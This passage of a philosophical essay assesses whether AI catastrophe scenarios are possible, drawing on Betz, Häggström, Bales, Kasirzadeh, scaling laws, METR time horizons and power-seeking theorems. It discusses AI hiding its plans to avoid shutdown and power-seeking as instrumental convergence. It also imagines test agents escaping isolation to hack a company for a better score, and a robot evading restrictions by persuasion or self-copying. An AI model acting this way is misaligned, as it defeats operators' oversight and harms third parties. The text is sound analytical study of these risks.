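The listeners also believed two things that seemed to conflict, and the ladder reconciled them. A person who thinks an AI catastrophe is impossible has nothing to reconcile and can expect it never to happen. If a fan had pointed out the ladder before the game, this would have shown that a fielder could get twenty feet up, but not that anyone would hit a ball there or that the groundskeeper wouldn't lock the ladder away first.

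### Betz on possible futures

The philosopher Gregor Betz has studied what justifies calling a future event possible, mainly in the context of climate change. *What's the worst case?* (Betz 2010) starts from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between certainty, risk and uncertainty. Under certainty we can say what will happen, under risk we can give probabilities, and under uncertainty we can say only what is possible. Betz thinks nobody can reliably predict the global climate, or many other systems, even in probabilities. Forecasters therefore need a method for justifying statements about what is possible, including the worst case.

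*What's the worst case?* (2019), a post of the same name on the climate scientist Judith Curry's blog, summarises his scheme. In it, "possible" means consistent with our relevant background knowledge. A possibility is verified if somebody has shown it to be possible, and unverified if somebody has put it forward but nobody has shown it to be either possible or impossible.

For example, suppose you want to reach the coast by noon and have to change trains once. If you have found two connecting trains in the timetable, arriving by noon is a verified possibility. If you have never seen the timetable and just can't think of a reason why the trains wouldn't connect, it is an unverified possibility. You might be late in either case, but in the first you have some evidence that you can get there by noon.

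Betz also contrasted two rules for admitting scenarios, described in Curry (2010). Under "modal inductivism", a statement about the future counts as possible only if we can infer from what we know that it is possible. Under "modal falsificationism", people may also invent scenarios, which count as possible as long as they don't conflict with what we know. Modal inductivism would exclude many AI catastrophe scenarios, while modal falsificationism would admit a great many because we know so little about systems far more capable than today's.

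An unverified scenario can still deserve attention. Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, lists neglecting relevant possibilities among the characteristic errors in scenario reasoning, along with putting illegitimate numbers on uncertainty. But anyone who says that a catastrophe "is possible" should say whether they mean only that nobody has refuted the scenario, or that they can explain why it fits what we know, which is a much stronger claim.

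Even a verified possibility in Betz's sense is epistemic rather than objective. If the timetable was out of date and the second train no longer ran, the journey was never objectively possible, although we had good grounds for thinking it was.

Some philosophers want possibilities to replace probabilities in climate science. Dethier opposes this in *Against possibilist interpretations of climate models*, which quotes a recommendation that probability density functions "should not be used in the climate context". Someone who presents a catastrophe scenario doesn't have to take a side, because saying that an event is possible doesn't imply that nobody should estimate its probability.

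### Answering one objection at a time

A common objection to AI catastrophe scenarios is that software has no body. A reasonable answer is that software can send instructions, which people and machines can carry out. This answer removes one reason for thinking the catastrophe impossible, but it doesn't show that anyone would follow the instructions or that following them would do enormous damage.

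Another objection is that we would switch the system off. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* quotes Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn off the computers. (Schmidt has since said that AI does pose an existential risk, though mainly through malicious use.) The paper combines his question with similar remarks by other sceptics into a "Checkpoints for Intervention" argument. Before a superintelligence could destroy us, the argument goes, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and then not shut it down. Humans could intervene at each step, so they can prevent the catastrophe.

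The paper replies that the last four checkpoints come after the superintelligence exists, and that relying on them means underestimating what it could do. For example, the superintelligence might make its own money on financial markets or win people over with persuasive messages.

Another, simpler problem is that a catastrophe can be possible even if humans can prevent it, just as some drivers run red lights when they could have stopped. To show that the catastrophe is impossible, the sceptic would need to show that people are bound to use at least one checkpoint in time. That is a claim about how people will behave in unfamiliar circumstances, and it needs as much evidence as the forecasts that sceptics criticise.

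Even if we have a good answer to each objection, the answers may not fit together. For example, we might say that an AI without a body could hire thousands of people, and that nobody would switch it off because it would hide its plans until it was too late. Each answer is fine by itself, but it is hard to hire thousands of people without being noticed. The scenario must either explain how the AI could do both or use a different answer, such as that people notice but depend on the AI too much to switch it off.

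Sienicki and Sienicki set out a chain from a hazardous AI process to real-world effects, large-scale spread, failed intervention, a civilisation-wide catastrophe, failed recovery and finally a permanent outcome. They hold that each step needs its own argument and that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the whole chain. To show that the steps could all occur in one scenario, each argument must also work in the circumstances produced by the earlier steps. For example, an argument that recovery would fail has to concern the damaged world in the scenario rather than today's world.

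The most direct evidence that all the conditions can hold at once is a case in which they did. Without such a case, an author can describe a single course of events in enough detail for other people to look for contradictions. If they find none, the scenario has not been refuted, but it is verified as possible only when someone shows that the whole course of events fits what we know.

### Can a superintelligence have a foolish goal?

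The best-developed dispute about joint possibility concerns whether a system could be intelligent enough to escape human control and still pursue a goal that no sensible person would endorse. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the standard case for existential risk needs both and isn't entitled to both. The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in the same year. As Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, reports it, they reconstruct the standard case like this:

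One argument for the possibility of an AI catastrophe has two premises. The first is that people may well build a superintelligent AI and would be unable to control it. The second is that an agent of any level of intelligence could have any goal. The conclusion is that a superintelligent AI would put humanity's existence at risk.

The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated in 2012. Müller and Cannon object that the premises use "intelligence" in different senses. The first premise refers to general intelligence, the ability to match or exceed humans in every relevant area, and the second to instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has.

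The usual illustration is an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, which turns the whole world, including its people, into paperclips. Such an AI would have to be very good at achieving goals. But Müller and Cannon argue that a superintelligence, which exceeds humans in virtually every domain, would also exceed them in ethics. It would therefore realise that killing everyone for paperclips is wrong, and would adopt a better goal. They consider four ways this could fail to happen. Intelligent agents might be unable to reflect on their goals, might be able to but not do it, might reflect on their goals but never revise them, or might revise them but not act on the revision.

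Häggström rejects the first option because a superintelligence can do any kind of thinking that humans can. He rejects the last because he defines an AI's goal as whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves the second open because how often an AI reflects on its final goals may depend on its design.

His case rests mainly on the third. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips has only that goal by which to judge a new one, so it will choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips. That will nearly always be the goal it already has. Häggström gives an exception, in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first AI adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises it a mountain of paperclips if it agrees. The first AI would then change its goal, but only because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

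Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary that an AI built to win at the board game Go could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but couldn't realise that killing everyone is bad. Häggström answers that the AI can consider the idea that killing everyone is bad, but may reject it as false. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone isn't bad, other things being equal. An intelligent agent would also reject the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but that doesn't mean it is unable to consider it.

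One might reply that killing everyone is bad whatever anyone's goals are. Häggström agrees that this could rescue Müller and Cannon's argument, but only if three disputed claims are all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that discovers them will act on them. He doubts this combination, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order", but concedes that if it holds, most of his own argument fails. He also admits that his argument is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

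Even the Tall Order might not prevent a catastrophe. If the true morality required as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might conclude that it should replace humans with matter arranged to feel more pleasure per kilogram, as Bostrom discusses. In an intermediate case, which Häggström credits to the researcher Stuart Armstrong, an AI's goals might change over time and settle on one of several possible end points. A catastrophe is then possible if at least one of the end points within reach is disastrous.

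Häggström seems to be right that a very intelligent agent could have a foolish goal without contradiction. But he has shown this for an idealised agent with a fixed final goal, and he has not shown that anyone could build a superintelligence like that. He concludes only that the risk is above zero, since we can't be certain of the Tall Order, and he adds that he doesn't mean a tiny number. This is a claim about epistemic possibility. If the Tall Order is true and morality favours keeping humans alive, the paperclip catastrophe was never objectively possible, even though we were right not to rule it out. The first premise, that a superintelligence would be out of human control, needs separate support.

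### Bales's polycrisis

Some scenarios avoid this dispute because they don't begin with a superintelligence fixed on one goal. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) assumes that no such agents appear in the coming decades. He also assumes that AI becomes much more capable and widespread, that no single actor dominates the world, and that change stays slow enough for people to engage with it. He doesn't argue for these assumptions, so his model describes what could happen if they hold.

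The model has three claims, which Bales labels HARMS, INTERACTION and CATASTROPHE. HARMS is the claim that AI will cause harm in several ways. Malicious people could use it for cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation and weapons. Even without malice, AI could cause accidents, unemployment, and greater concentration of wealth and power.

INTERACTION is the claim that these harms together will be much worse than the sum of what each would cause alone. Bales's main reason is that some of them weaken society's ability to deal with the rest. Inequality can lead to unrest and weaken the state. Repeated emergencies use up money and staff, as when Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people who can buy protection from the harms have less reason to do anything about them, and disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is.

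According to CATASTROPHE, the combined harm will be large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Bales describes three ways this might happen. A small group of people, companies or countries might gain extreme and lasting power. AI systems might come to make most of the important decisions, because groups that refused to delegate to them would lose out to groups that delegated. Or AI systems might try to seize power and succeed because society was already too weak to resist them. In the first case a few humans still control the future, so without mass death it wouldn't be a catastrophic AI failure in the sense used here.

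Bales concludes that a catastrophic polycrisis is plausible enough to call for further evaluation. He doesn't claim to have shown that it is inevitable or even more likely than not, and he leaves open whether the risk calls for mitigation. Plausibility here is more than bare possibility because it rests on evidence that the mechanisms work, but Bales doesn't assign it a probability. He compares his approach to that of NASA, which examines failures that might plausibly wreck a space mission without first proving that they will occur.

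Bales also addresses two apparent conflicts in his scenario. The first is that extreme concentration of power seems to contradict the assumption that no single actor dominates, but he intends that assumption to describe only how things start. The second is that the polycrisis weakens states, while a lasting dictatorship needs a strong one. He answers that some states could weaken while others grew stronger, or that a coup in a weak state could later make that state strong.

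Bales cites many studies of individual harms, such as AI-written phishing emails, but calls any argument about the final step speculative. He also deliberately focuses on what could go wrong. He mentions that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that reduces other harms, but sets such effects aside. That is reasonable when describing how a catastrophe could happen, but we can't infer from his argument how often interactions of this kind would make things better instead.

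### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that an existential catastrophe from AI could develop gradually as well as suddenly. She calls the familiar picture, in which a superintelligence abruptly overwhelms us, the decisive hypothesis. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience over time until a shock triggers an irreversible collapse. Three features distinguish this path: local effects add up across different systems, AI is connected to some but not all critical infrastructure, and changes in one part of society feed back into others.

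Her illustration is set in 2035, when AI is used in almost every part of daily life. It is called MISTER, for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, trust erosion, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. Convincing fake videos and personalised propaganda deepen social divisions. Criminals break into household devices, and networks of hijacked devices attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens constantly, people censor themselves, and trust in institutions falls. Deceptive financial products and automated trading make markets unstable.

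Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down the weakened markets, and riots follow. People who have spent years consuming disinformation can't agree on a response, and AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start making worse errors. Governments are too busy with crises at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

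Kasirzadeh describes recovery as extremely challenging and irreversible collapse as a real potential, but her scenario stops here, without showing how the collapse becomes irreversible. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She answers that the modern world is much more interconnected, citing how Covid disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This explains how a crisis could spread worldwide, but not why it would be permanent, and Covid's disruption wasn't. In Sienicki and Sienicki's terms, the last two steps of the chain still need an argument.

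Kasirzadeh says that the accumulative hypothesis needs further support and suggests computer simulations of how the risks interact. She also sees no inherent reason to think it less likely than the decisive hypothesis. This claim compares likelihoods, so it goes beyond possibility, and having no reason to rank one hypothesis below another isn't evidence that they are equally likely. Bales regards her account as complementary to his own and describes her scenario as knowingly speculative. It is probably best to treat the scenario as an unverified possibility in Betz's sense, with better support for its early steps than for its ending.

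### What a smaller incident could show

An incident smaller than a catastrophe would also provide some direct evidence that the conditions are jointly possible, if limited versions of all of them held in it at once.

Imagine a developer tests the hacking abilities of a group of AI agents on computers it believes are isolated. The agents escape and break into another company, whose files would help them score better on the test. The company notices the attack but can't tell who is behind it. A week later, the developer traces the attack to its own agents and shuts them down.

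In this imagined incident, limited versions of the first three conditions for an AI catastrophe hold. The agents can break into a company. They have access to it, although their operator believes they are isolated. They act harmfully without hostility towards people, somewhat like the boat-racing system. The incident would not show that AI systems can do enormous damage or get access to the means of doing it.

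The fourth condition, that people fail to stop the system, is only partly met. Schmidt asked whether humans wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. Here they do both, but too late to prevent the break-in. Still, they never lose the ability to act against the agents, as they would have to for a permanent loss of control.

Such an incident would tell us something that separate tests of each condition can't, because the conditions would have occurred together. Write C\*, A\*, H\* and F\* for the limited versions of capability, access, harmful action and failure to stop the system. Whatever happens is possible, so:

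If C\* and A\* and H\* and F\* all hold in one case, then ◇(C\* and A\* and H\* and F\*).

It doesn't follow that the full-strength conditions can all hold together. Breaking into one company is a long way from killing vast numbers of people, and operators might guard a system capable of mass killing much more closely. They might also fail to, as the developer in the example did. The incident would be a reason to test isolation before relying on it, but it wouldn't show how stronger measures would perform.

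An incident of this kind would lend less support to the other scenarios. Bales lists AI-enabled cyberattacks among the harms, and the incident would make the coordinated attacks in Kasirzadeh's story easier to believe, but it would provide no evidence that such harms compound each other or that society couldn't recover. It also wouldn't settle Häggström's dispute with Müller and Cannon. Breaking into a company for a test score looks like instrumental intelligence serving a trivial goal, but Müller and Cannon's objection concerns superintelligent agents, which the agents in the example are not.

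An incident like this might also change fewer minds than one would expect. *Why They Disagree* compared arguments that guests on Lex Fridman's podcast made about existential risk, and found that opposing sides rarely disagree about current facts and mostly disagree about forecasts and causes. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree about the current state of the technology but disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether we could recover from failures. The incident would be a good reason to reconsider for anyone who thought that AI agents couldn't carry out an attack their operator never intended. But someone who thought that they could, and that people would catch them before they did anything irreversible, could accept every fact about the incident without changing their mind.

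## Are there laws of AI development from which a catastrophe could be derived?

Laws of AI development would help to settle disagreements about forecasts. An author could use covering laws of the kind Hempel described to derive a catastrophe from facts about today's systems, much as an astronomer derives an eclipse. Researchers have proposed regularities about training, the speed of progress, the goals of AI systems and the effects of extreme optimisation. None of these entails a catastrophe, though the reasons differ.

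### Laws and trends

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper criticised theories of history that mistook trends for laws. A law applies wherever its conditions hold, whereas a trend is a fact about what happened in a particular place and period. His example of a trend was population growth, which might continue for centuries and then change within a decade.

Suppose the water in a bath has risen by two centimetres a minute for ten minutes. We can explain this trend by the running tap and the plug. The explanation also gives us some idea of when the trend will end, such as when someone turns off the tap or the water reaches the overflow. A person with only the measurements wouldn't know to expect this. Popper accepted trends that people could explain by their conditions, but objected to treating a trend as if it had none, which he blamed on a failure to imagine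 the conditions changing.

If an author uses a trend where Hempel's model requires a law, the argument also needs the premise that the conditions behind the trend will last. For AI, these conditions include enough money, chips, electricity and data, and governments that allow the work to continue.

Popper also argued that we can't predict history because it depends on the growth of knowledge, and we can't know today what we will discover only tomorrow. He seems right about the content of discoveries, but we can sometimes predict how fast a field will improve on some measure without knowing which ideas will produce the improvement.

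### Scaling laws

A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind found that the loss falls in a regular way as the model and its training data grow. Their formula is known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after one of their models:

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

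L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the amount of training text. The other letters are constants estimated from experiments. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. Since α is about a third, halving the second term takes roughly eight times as many parameters.

This formula is closer to one of Hempel's laws than to a trend. It doesn't mention dates, and it supports claims about what would have happened if DeepMind had trained a somewhat larger model in the same way. But to get a forecast from it, we have to add how fast companies will increase N and D, and that is a trend. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computation used to train leading models has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010, and notes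 that shortages of electricity or capital, or slow economic growth, could constrain this.

The formula also predicts only the loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, and not which tasks the model will be able to do. A more direct regularity relates training compute to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many tests. Using Epoch's data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that ten times as much compute goes with about 15 more ECI points. With compute on a logarithmic scale, this relationship has looked close to a straight line across many orders of magnitude.

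However, there is little public data on the compute used for models since 2024. Developers also rely increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets feedback on the results, and they have published few scaling laws for it. Training methods also keep changing. One study cited by Cunningham and colleagues estimates that better algorithms make pretraining about 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale, but 2.5 times at the largest scale. A curve fitted to one set of methods may therefore not hold for the next.

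### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in a more intuitive unit, the time tasks take skilled people. It measures or estimates this time for a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has an AI system attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating task length to the system's chance of success. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon means the system should succeed about half the time on tasks in the suite that take a human expert two hours, not that it can work alone for two hours.

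*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If H₀ is today's horizon and d is the doubling time, the trend predicts that after a time t:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

METR (2026) recalculated the trend in January 2026, after expanding its suite from 170 tasks to 228. The doubling time was 196 days over the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Forecasts depend heavily on the period chosen. A system with a 16-hour horizon needs about seven more doublings to reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. This would take about 45 months at 196 days per doubling, but about 20 months at 89 days.

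The doubling time depends partly on the tasks. Since 2023, it was 165 days with the old suite and 131 days with the new one. The new suite cut the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%. Long tasks are a particular problem, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it expected to take eight hours or more. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the new suite.

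Two independent analyses reach different conclusions about how much this matters. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

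Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult tasks of each length are for AI systems and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means a steady doubling time needn't reflect steady progress. Some of the fast growth since 2024 may come from the easier range below 30 minutes, since METR estimated the horizon of GPT-4o, released that year, at only about six minutes.

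The data can't show how long the trend will last, either. METR prefers an exponential curve to a logistic one, which levels off, because it has seen no sign of the growth slowing. But it points out that the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can imply very different ceilings.

In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring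 philosophical arguments.

Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues from data inside OpenAI and Google that the tasks AI completes in messy real work are much shorter than the benchmark trend implies, and that the gap is growing. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, another leading developer. If he is right, METR's trend may be accurate for the kind of task it measures and still be a poor guide to work in general.

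If the trend were a law and applied to all work, we could derive from it how capable AI systems would be on a given date. This would establish at most one of the four conditions for a catastrophe, that the systems are capable enough. We would still have to show that they would have access, act harmfully and not be stopped.

### When would AI research sustain its own acceleration?

A trend in AI progress could also change because AI systems do more of the research. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, so that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues show that this doesn't follow, because if each improvement is harder to find than the last, better researchers may only keep progress at its old rate, or progress may still slow.

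They ask when progress would keep accelerating even if human staff, computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability. Let Ȧ (pronounced "A dot") be the rate at which researchers improve it, and C the capabilities of AI systems. An elasticity, written ε, is the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another. The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is:

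ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

The first term covers the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. For example, past discoveries may provide useful tools but leave fewer easy improvements to find. The product covers feedback through AI itself, where better algorithms produce more capable systems that find further improvements faster.

The threshold is 1 because progress here means proportional growth, Ȧ/A. If the total elasticity is 1.2, raising A by 10% raises Ȧ by about 12%, so the growth rate rises. If the total is 0.8, Ȧ rises by about 8%, and the growth rate falls.

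To compare this with data, Cunningham and colleagues combine people, experiments and AI assistance into a single quantity called research effort, R. With some rearrangement, the condition becomes:

(return to research) × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the last term they use 6.5, the slope of ECI against the logarithm of compute, assuming that better algorithms raise capabilities in the same way as more compute. The condition is then met if ε(R,C) exceeds 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

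They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained about 16 ECI points since early 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers wasn't clearly above zero. Since ln(4)/16 is 0.087, each point was worth about 9% in productivity. Multiplying this by 6.5 gives 0.56, a little over half of what the condition requires. The fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, so the true value may be lower.

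This suggests that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration. But 9% is an average for the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to be rising, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold than the average suggests. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

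METR then published a report on Anthropic in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) cautions that the scores come from tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement. It adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment more than they should.

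The report doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. A tool that made every researcher twice as productive and then never improved could also double the rate of progress for a while. The condition concerns what would happen if outside inputs such as compute stopped growing, and METR didn't find that they had stopped growing. Still, the finding is a good reason to redo the September calculation with newer data.

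Even if the condition is met, it may not stay met. Suppose a training run consists of two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. However much AI improves it, the run will still need at least 50 units, so overall efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". Progress could also accelerate in narrow, easily checked work, such as optimising algorithms, without accelerating in most other work.

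*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold from a different model, which includes the delay between research and deployment and the way easy discoveries gradually run out. In this model, too, the transition doesn't come at any particular level of intelligence. The paper points out that existing evaluations don't identify the most important effect, which is how much an improvement in AI's research ability speeds up later development.

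These models meet Popper's requirement because they specify the conditions under which a trend would continue or change. The inequality follows mathematically once we accept the model, and the uncertainty is about the elasticities. But the model predicts faster progress, not a catastrophe. Cunningham and colleagues say that an acceleration would leave less time to put safeguards in place. That makes it easier to see how people could fail to stop a dangerous system, but it doesn't show that anyone would build one or that people would fail to stop it.

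### Do most goals lead to power-seeking?

The instrumental convergence thesis concerns the harmful behaviour itself. It holds that certain subgoals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, help achieve a wide range of final goals. For example, a system whose goal is to prove theorems could use money to hire mathematicians or buy computers. The thesis allows for exceptions, since a system whose goal is to do nothing has little use for money.

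Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of it in a 2021 paper, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In a simple case of the kind they consider, an agent chooses between two doors. The left door leads to shutdown, and the right door leads to a room from which the agent can reach any one of three other outcomes. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest reward is on the right. So an agent that always chooses the highest reward will avoid shutdown under three quarters of the assignments.

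Power, in their sense, is roughly the average reward an agent could obtain from a given position across many possible reward functions. If each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the average is 1/2 for shutdown and 3/4 for the room, because in the room the agent can choose the highest of three rewards.

The general theorems cover environments with finitely many states, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Turner and colleagues assume that the agent behaves optimally, and their results about long-run behaviour also assume that it gives enough weight to rewards in the distant future. Roughly, if the outcomes available after one choice include a copy of those available after another, plus some more, the choice with more options is optimal for most reward functions. "Most" means that if we take any reward function and swap its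 rewards among the states in every possible way, that choice is at least as good as the other under at least half of the resulting versions.

Mathematically, this is as secure as a law could be, but it may not apply to the AI systems that people will build. Developers don't assign rewards at random. If they succeed in training a system to accept shutdown, they have picked one of the 6 assignments out of 24 in which shutdown comes first, and the other 18 don't matter. Bales and colleagues argue more generally that what matters is which subgoals are useful for the goals that future systems will actually have. They add that this affects some of the critics' arguments as well as the theorems. But training can produce goals that the developers didn't intend, so we can't assume that the system will have one of the 6 assignments.

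Power in the technical sense needn't be power over anyone. A student who chooses the degree that leaves the most careers open is seeking power by this definition, but she isn't taking anything from other students. We could derive a loss of human control from the theorems only if we showed that a system's best way to keep its options open is to remove ours.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow considers an agent that has random desires and chooses rationally. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, or offer more choices later. But he found no general bias towards the other subgoals Bostrom listed, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe. The third bias is close to what Turner and colleagues proved, so the dispute is mostly about how much follows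 from it. Bales and colleagues object that Gallow's negative results depend on drawing desires at random from all possible desires.

In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*, David Thorstad raises several challenges to using the leading theorems to support the claim that AI systems would disempower humanity. Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic. In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?*, he concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but that it may not help us much to predict behaviour. We often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know something about what it wants. For example, a laboratory might be more useful than a newspaper to one agent and less useful to another. Tarsney thinks the claim is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would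 help with almost any goal.

So the thesis may be weakest for current systems and strongest for those in the most alarming scenarios. This gives those scenarios some support but doesn't make them more likely to arise.

Some defenders of the argument from instrumental convergence claim something weaker than a law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne treat instrumental convergence as one reason to think humanity is less likely to align powerful AI, and say that none of the challenges they raise proves alignment will fail. They accept that an agent, like most states, can want some power without wanting it enough to destroy everyone else. They suggest that the argument would be stronger if we assumed more about how people will treat AI systems. A system that expects its owners to keep frustrating its goals and then replace it with a newer model has more reason to resist them. This plausibly strengthens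 the argument, but it adds a forecast about human behaviour, which a law of AI goals was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

Goodhart's law, from economics, holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. If a hospital rewards doctors for short waiting lists, they may find ways to keep patients off the list. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, consider a far more drastic version, Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. Its weak form is the hypothesis that pursuing virtually any goal specification to the extreme would cause human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true.

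One argument for such a law has four steps. The first is that people will specify their values imperfectly, because concepts such as "happiness" are hard to define in terms of basic physics. The second is that a system with a flawed goal will have reason to disrupt its environment, because it can use almost anything as a resource. The third is that this disruption, taken to the extreme, will kill us, because we depend on our bodies and the environment. The fourth is that restrictions won't save us, because a powerful enough agent will get around them.

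To illustrate the last step, they imagine drawing a chalk circle around a dangerous robot and ordering it to stay inside. The robot might persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot that nobody has ordered to stay put, rub out the chalk, or do something we hadn't thought of.

Of all the regularities considered here, only the weak law has a catastrophe as its conclusion, but it is a law about a limit. Every bridge will collapse under a heavy enough load, but we can't infer from this whether the next lorry will bring one down. Similarly, the weak law leaves open how much optimisation would be fatal and whether any real system could reach that point. Kovarik and colleagues point out that even someone who is generally sceptical about AI risk could accept it.

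How could anyone test the law? Experiments with very powerful AI would be reckless unless we were already confident that the law was false, so Kovarik and colleagues look for theoretical models. A model doesn't have to be accurate in every respect. Suppose someone argues that a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. We could examine this argument with a crude model, but not with one in which the Moon stands still. For the same reason, a model has to meet these conditions to be informative about their argument for extinction:

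- Its designers must have built or chosen it mainly as a reasonably accurate model of the real problem.
- Concepts such as "human" and "harm" can't be basic elements of it. A model in which the agent simply chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm" assumes away the difficulty of specifying values.
- The agent must be able to change or dismantle virtually anything in the environment.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction. In the boat-racing game, a crash might represent the death of the captain, but that isn't enough.
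- It must include at least one way round restrictions. Other agents might respond flexibly to what the agent does, the agent might be able to copy itself, the restrictions might exist only inside an environment it can alter, or the environment might work in ways its designers don't know about.

These conditions are necessary for a useful model, not for a catastrophe, and they may not be sufficient for a useful model. To get a rigorous theoretical result, experts would also need to find the agent's near-optimal strategies and prove that they are near-optimal. Researchers can do this for simple problems and for some forms of poker. But each of the other conditions makes a model harder to solve, and nobody can solve the real world, which meets all of them.

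This is why Kovarik and colleagues suggest that the risk of extinction might be invisible to current scientific methods. Models simple enough to solve may leave out what makes AI dangerous, models that include it may be too complicated to solve, and direct experiments might cause the disaster they were meant to investigate. Kovarik and colleagues haven't proved that every adequate model must be too complex. If they are right, our failure to demonstrate the risk would be poor evidence for or against its existence.

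Kovarik and colleagues also suggest dividing the question into smaller problems that simpler models could handle. This seems sensible, although someone would still have to show that the answers are consistent with each other. A forecast would also require a quantitative version of the law, specifying how much optimisation is too much. Nobody knows how to convert hours of time horizon or ECI points into an amount of optimisation. So even if METR's trend continued for years and the weak law were true, we couldn't use them to derive when a catastrophe would occur, or whether any system would ever become powerful enough to cause one.

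## Do the arguments that claim sufficient conditions for catastrophe succeed?

An argument about AI does not need a law of development if its conclusion is conditional. "If you drop this glass on the stone floor, it will break" can be true even if nobody drops the glass. Several authors argue similarly that a certain kind of AI system, or a certain state of society, would be enough to cause a catastrophe whenever it arose.

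### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

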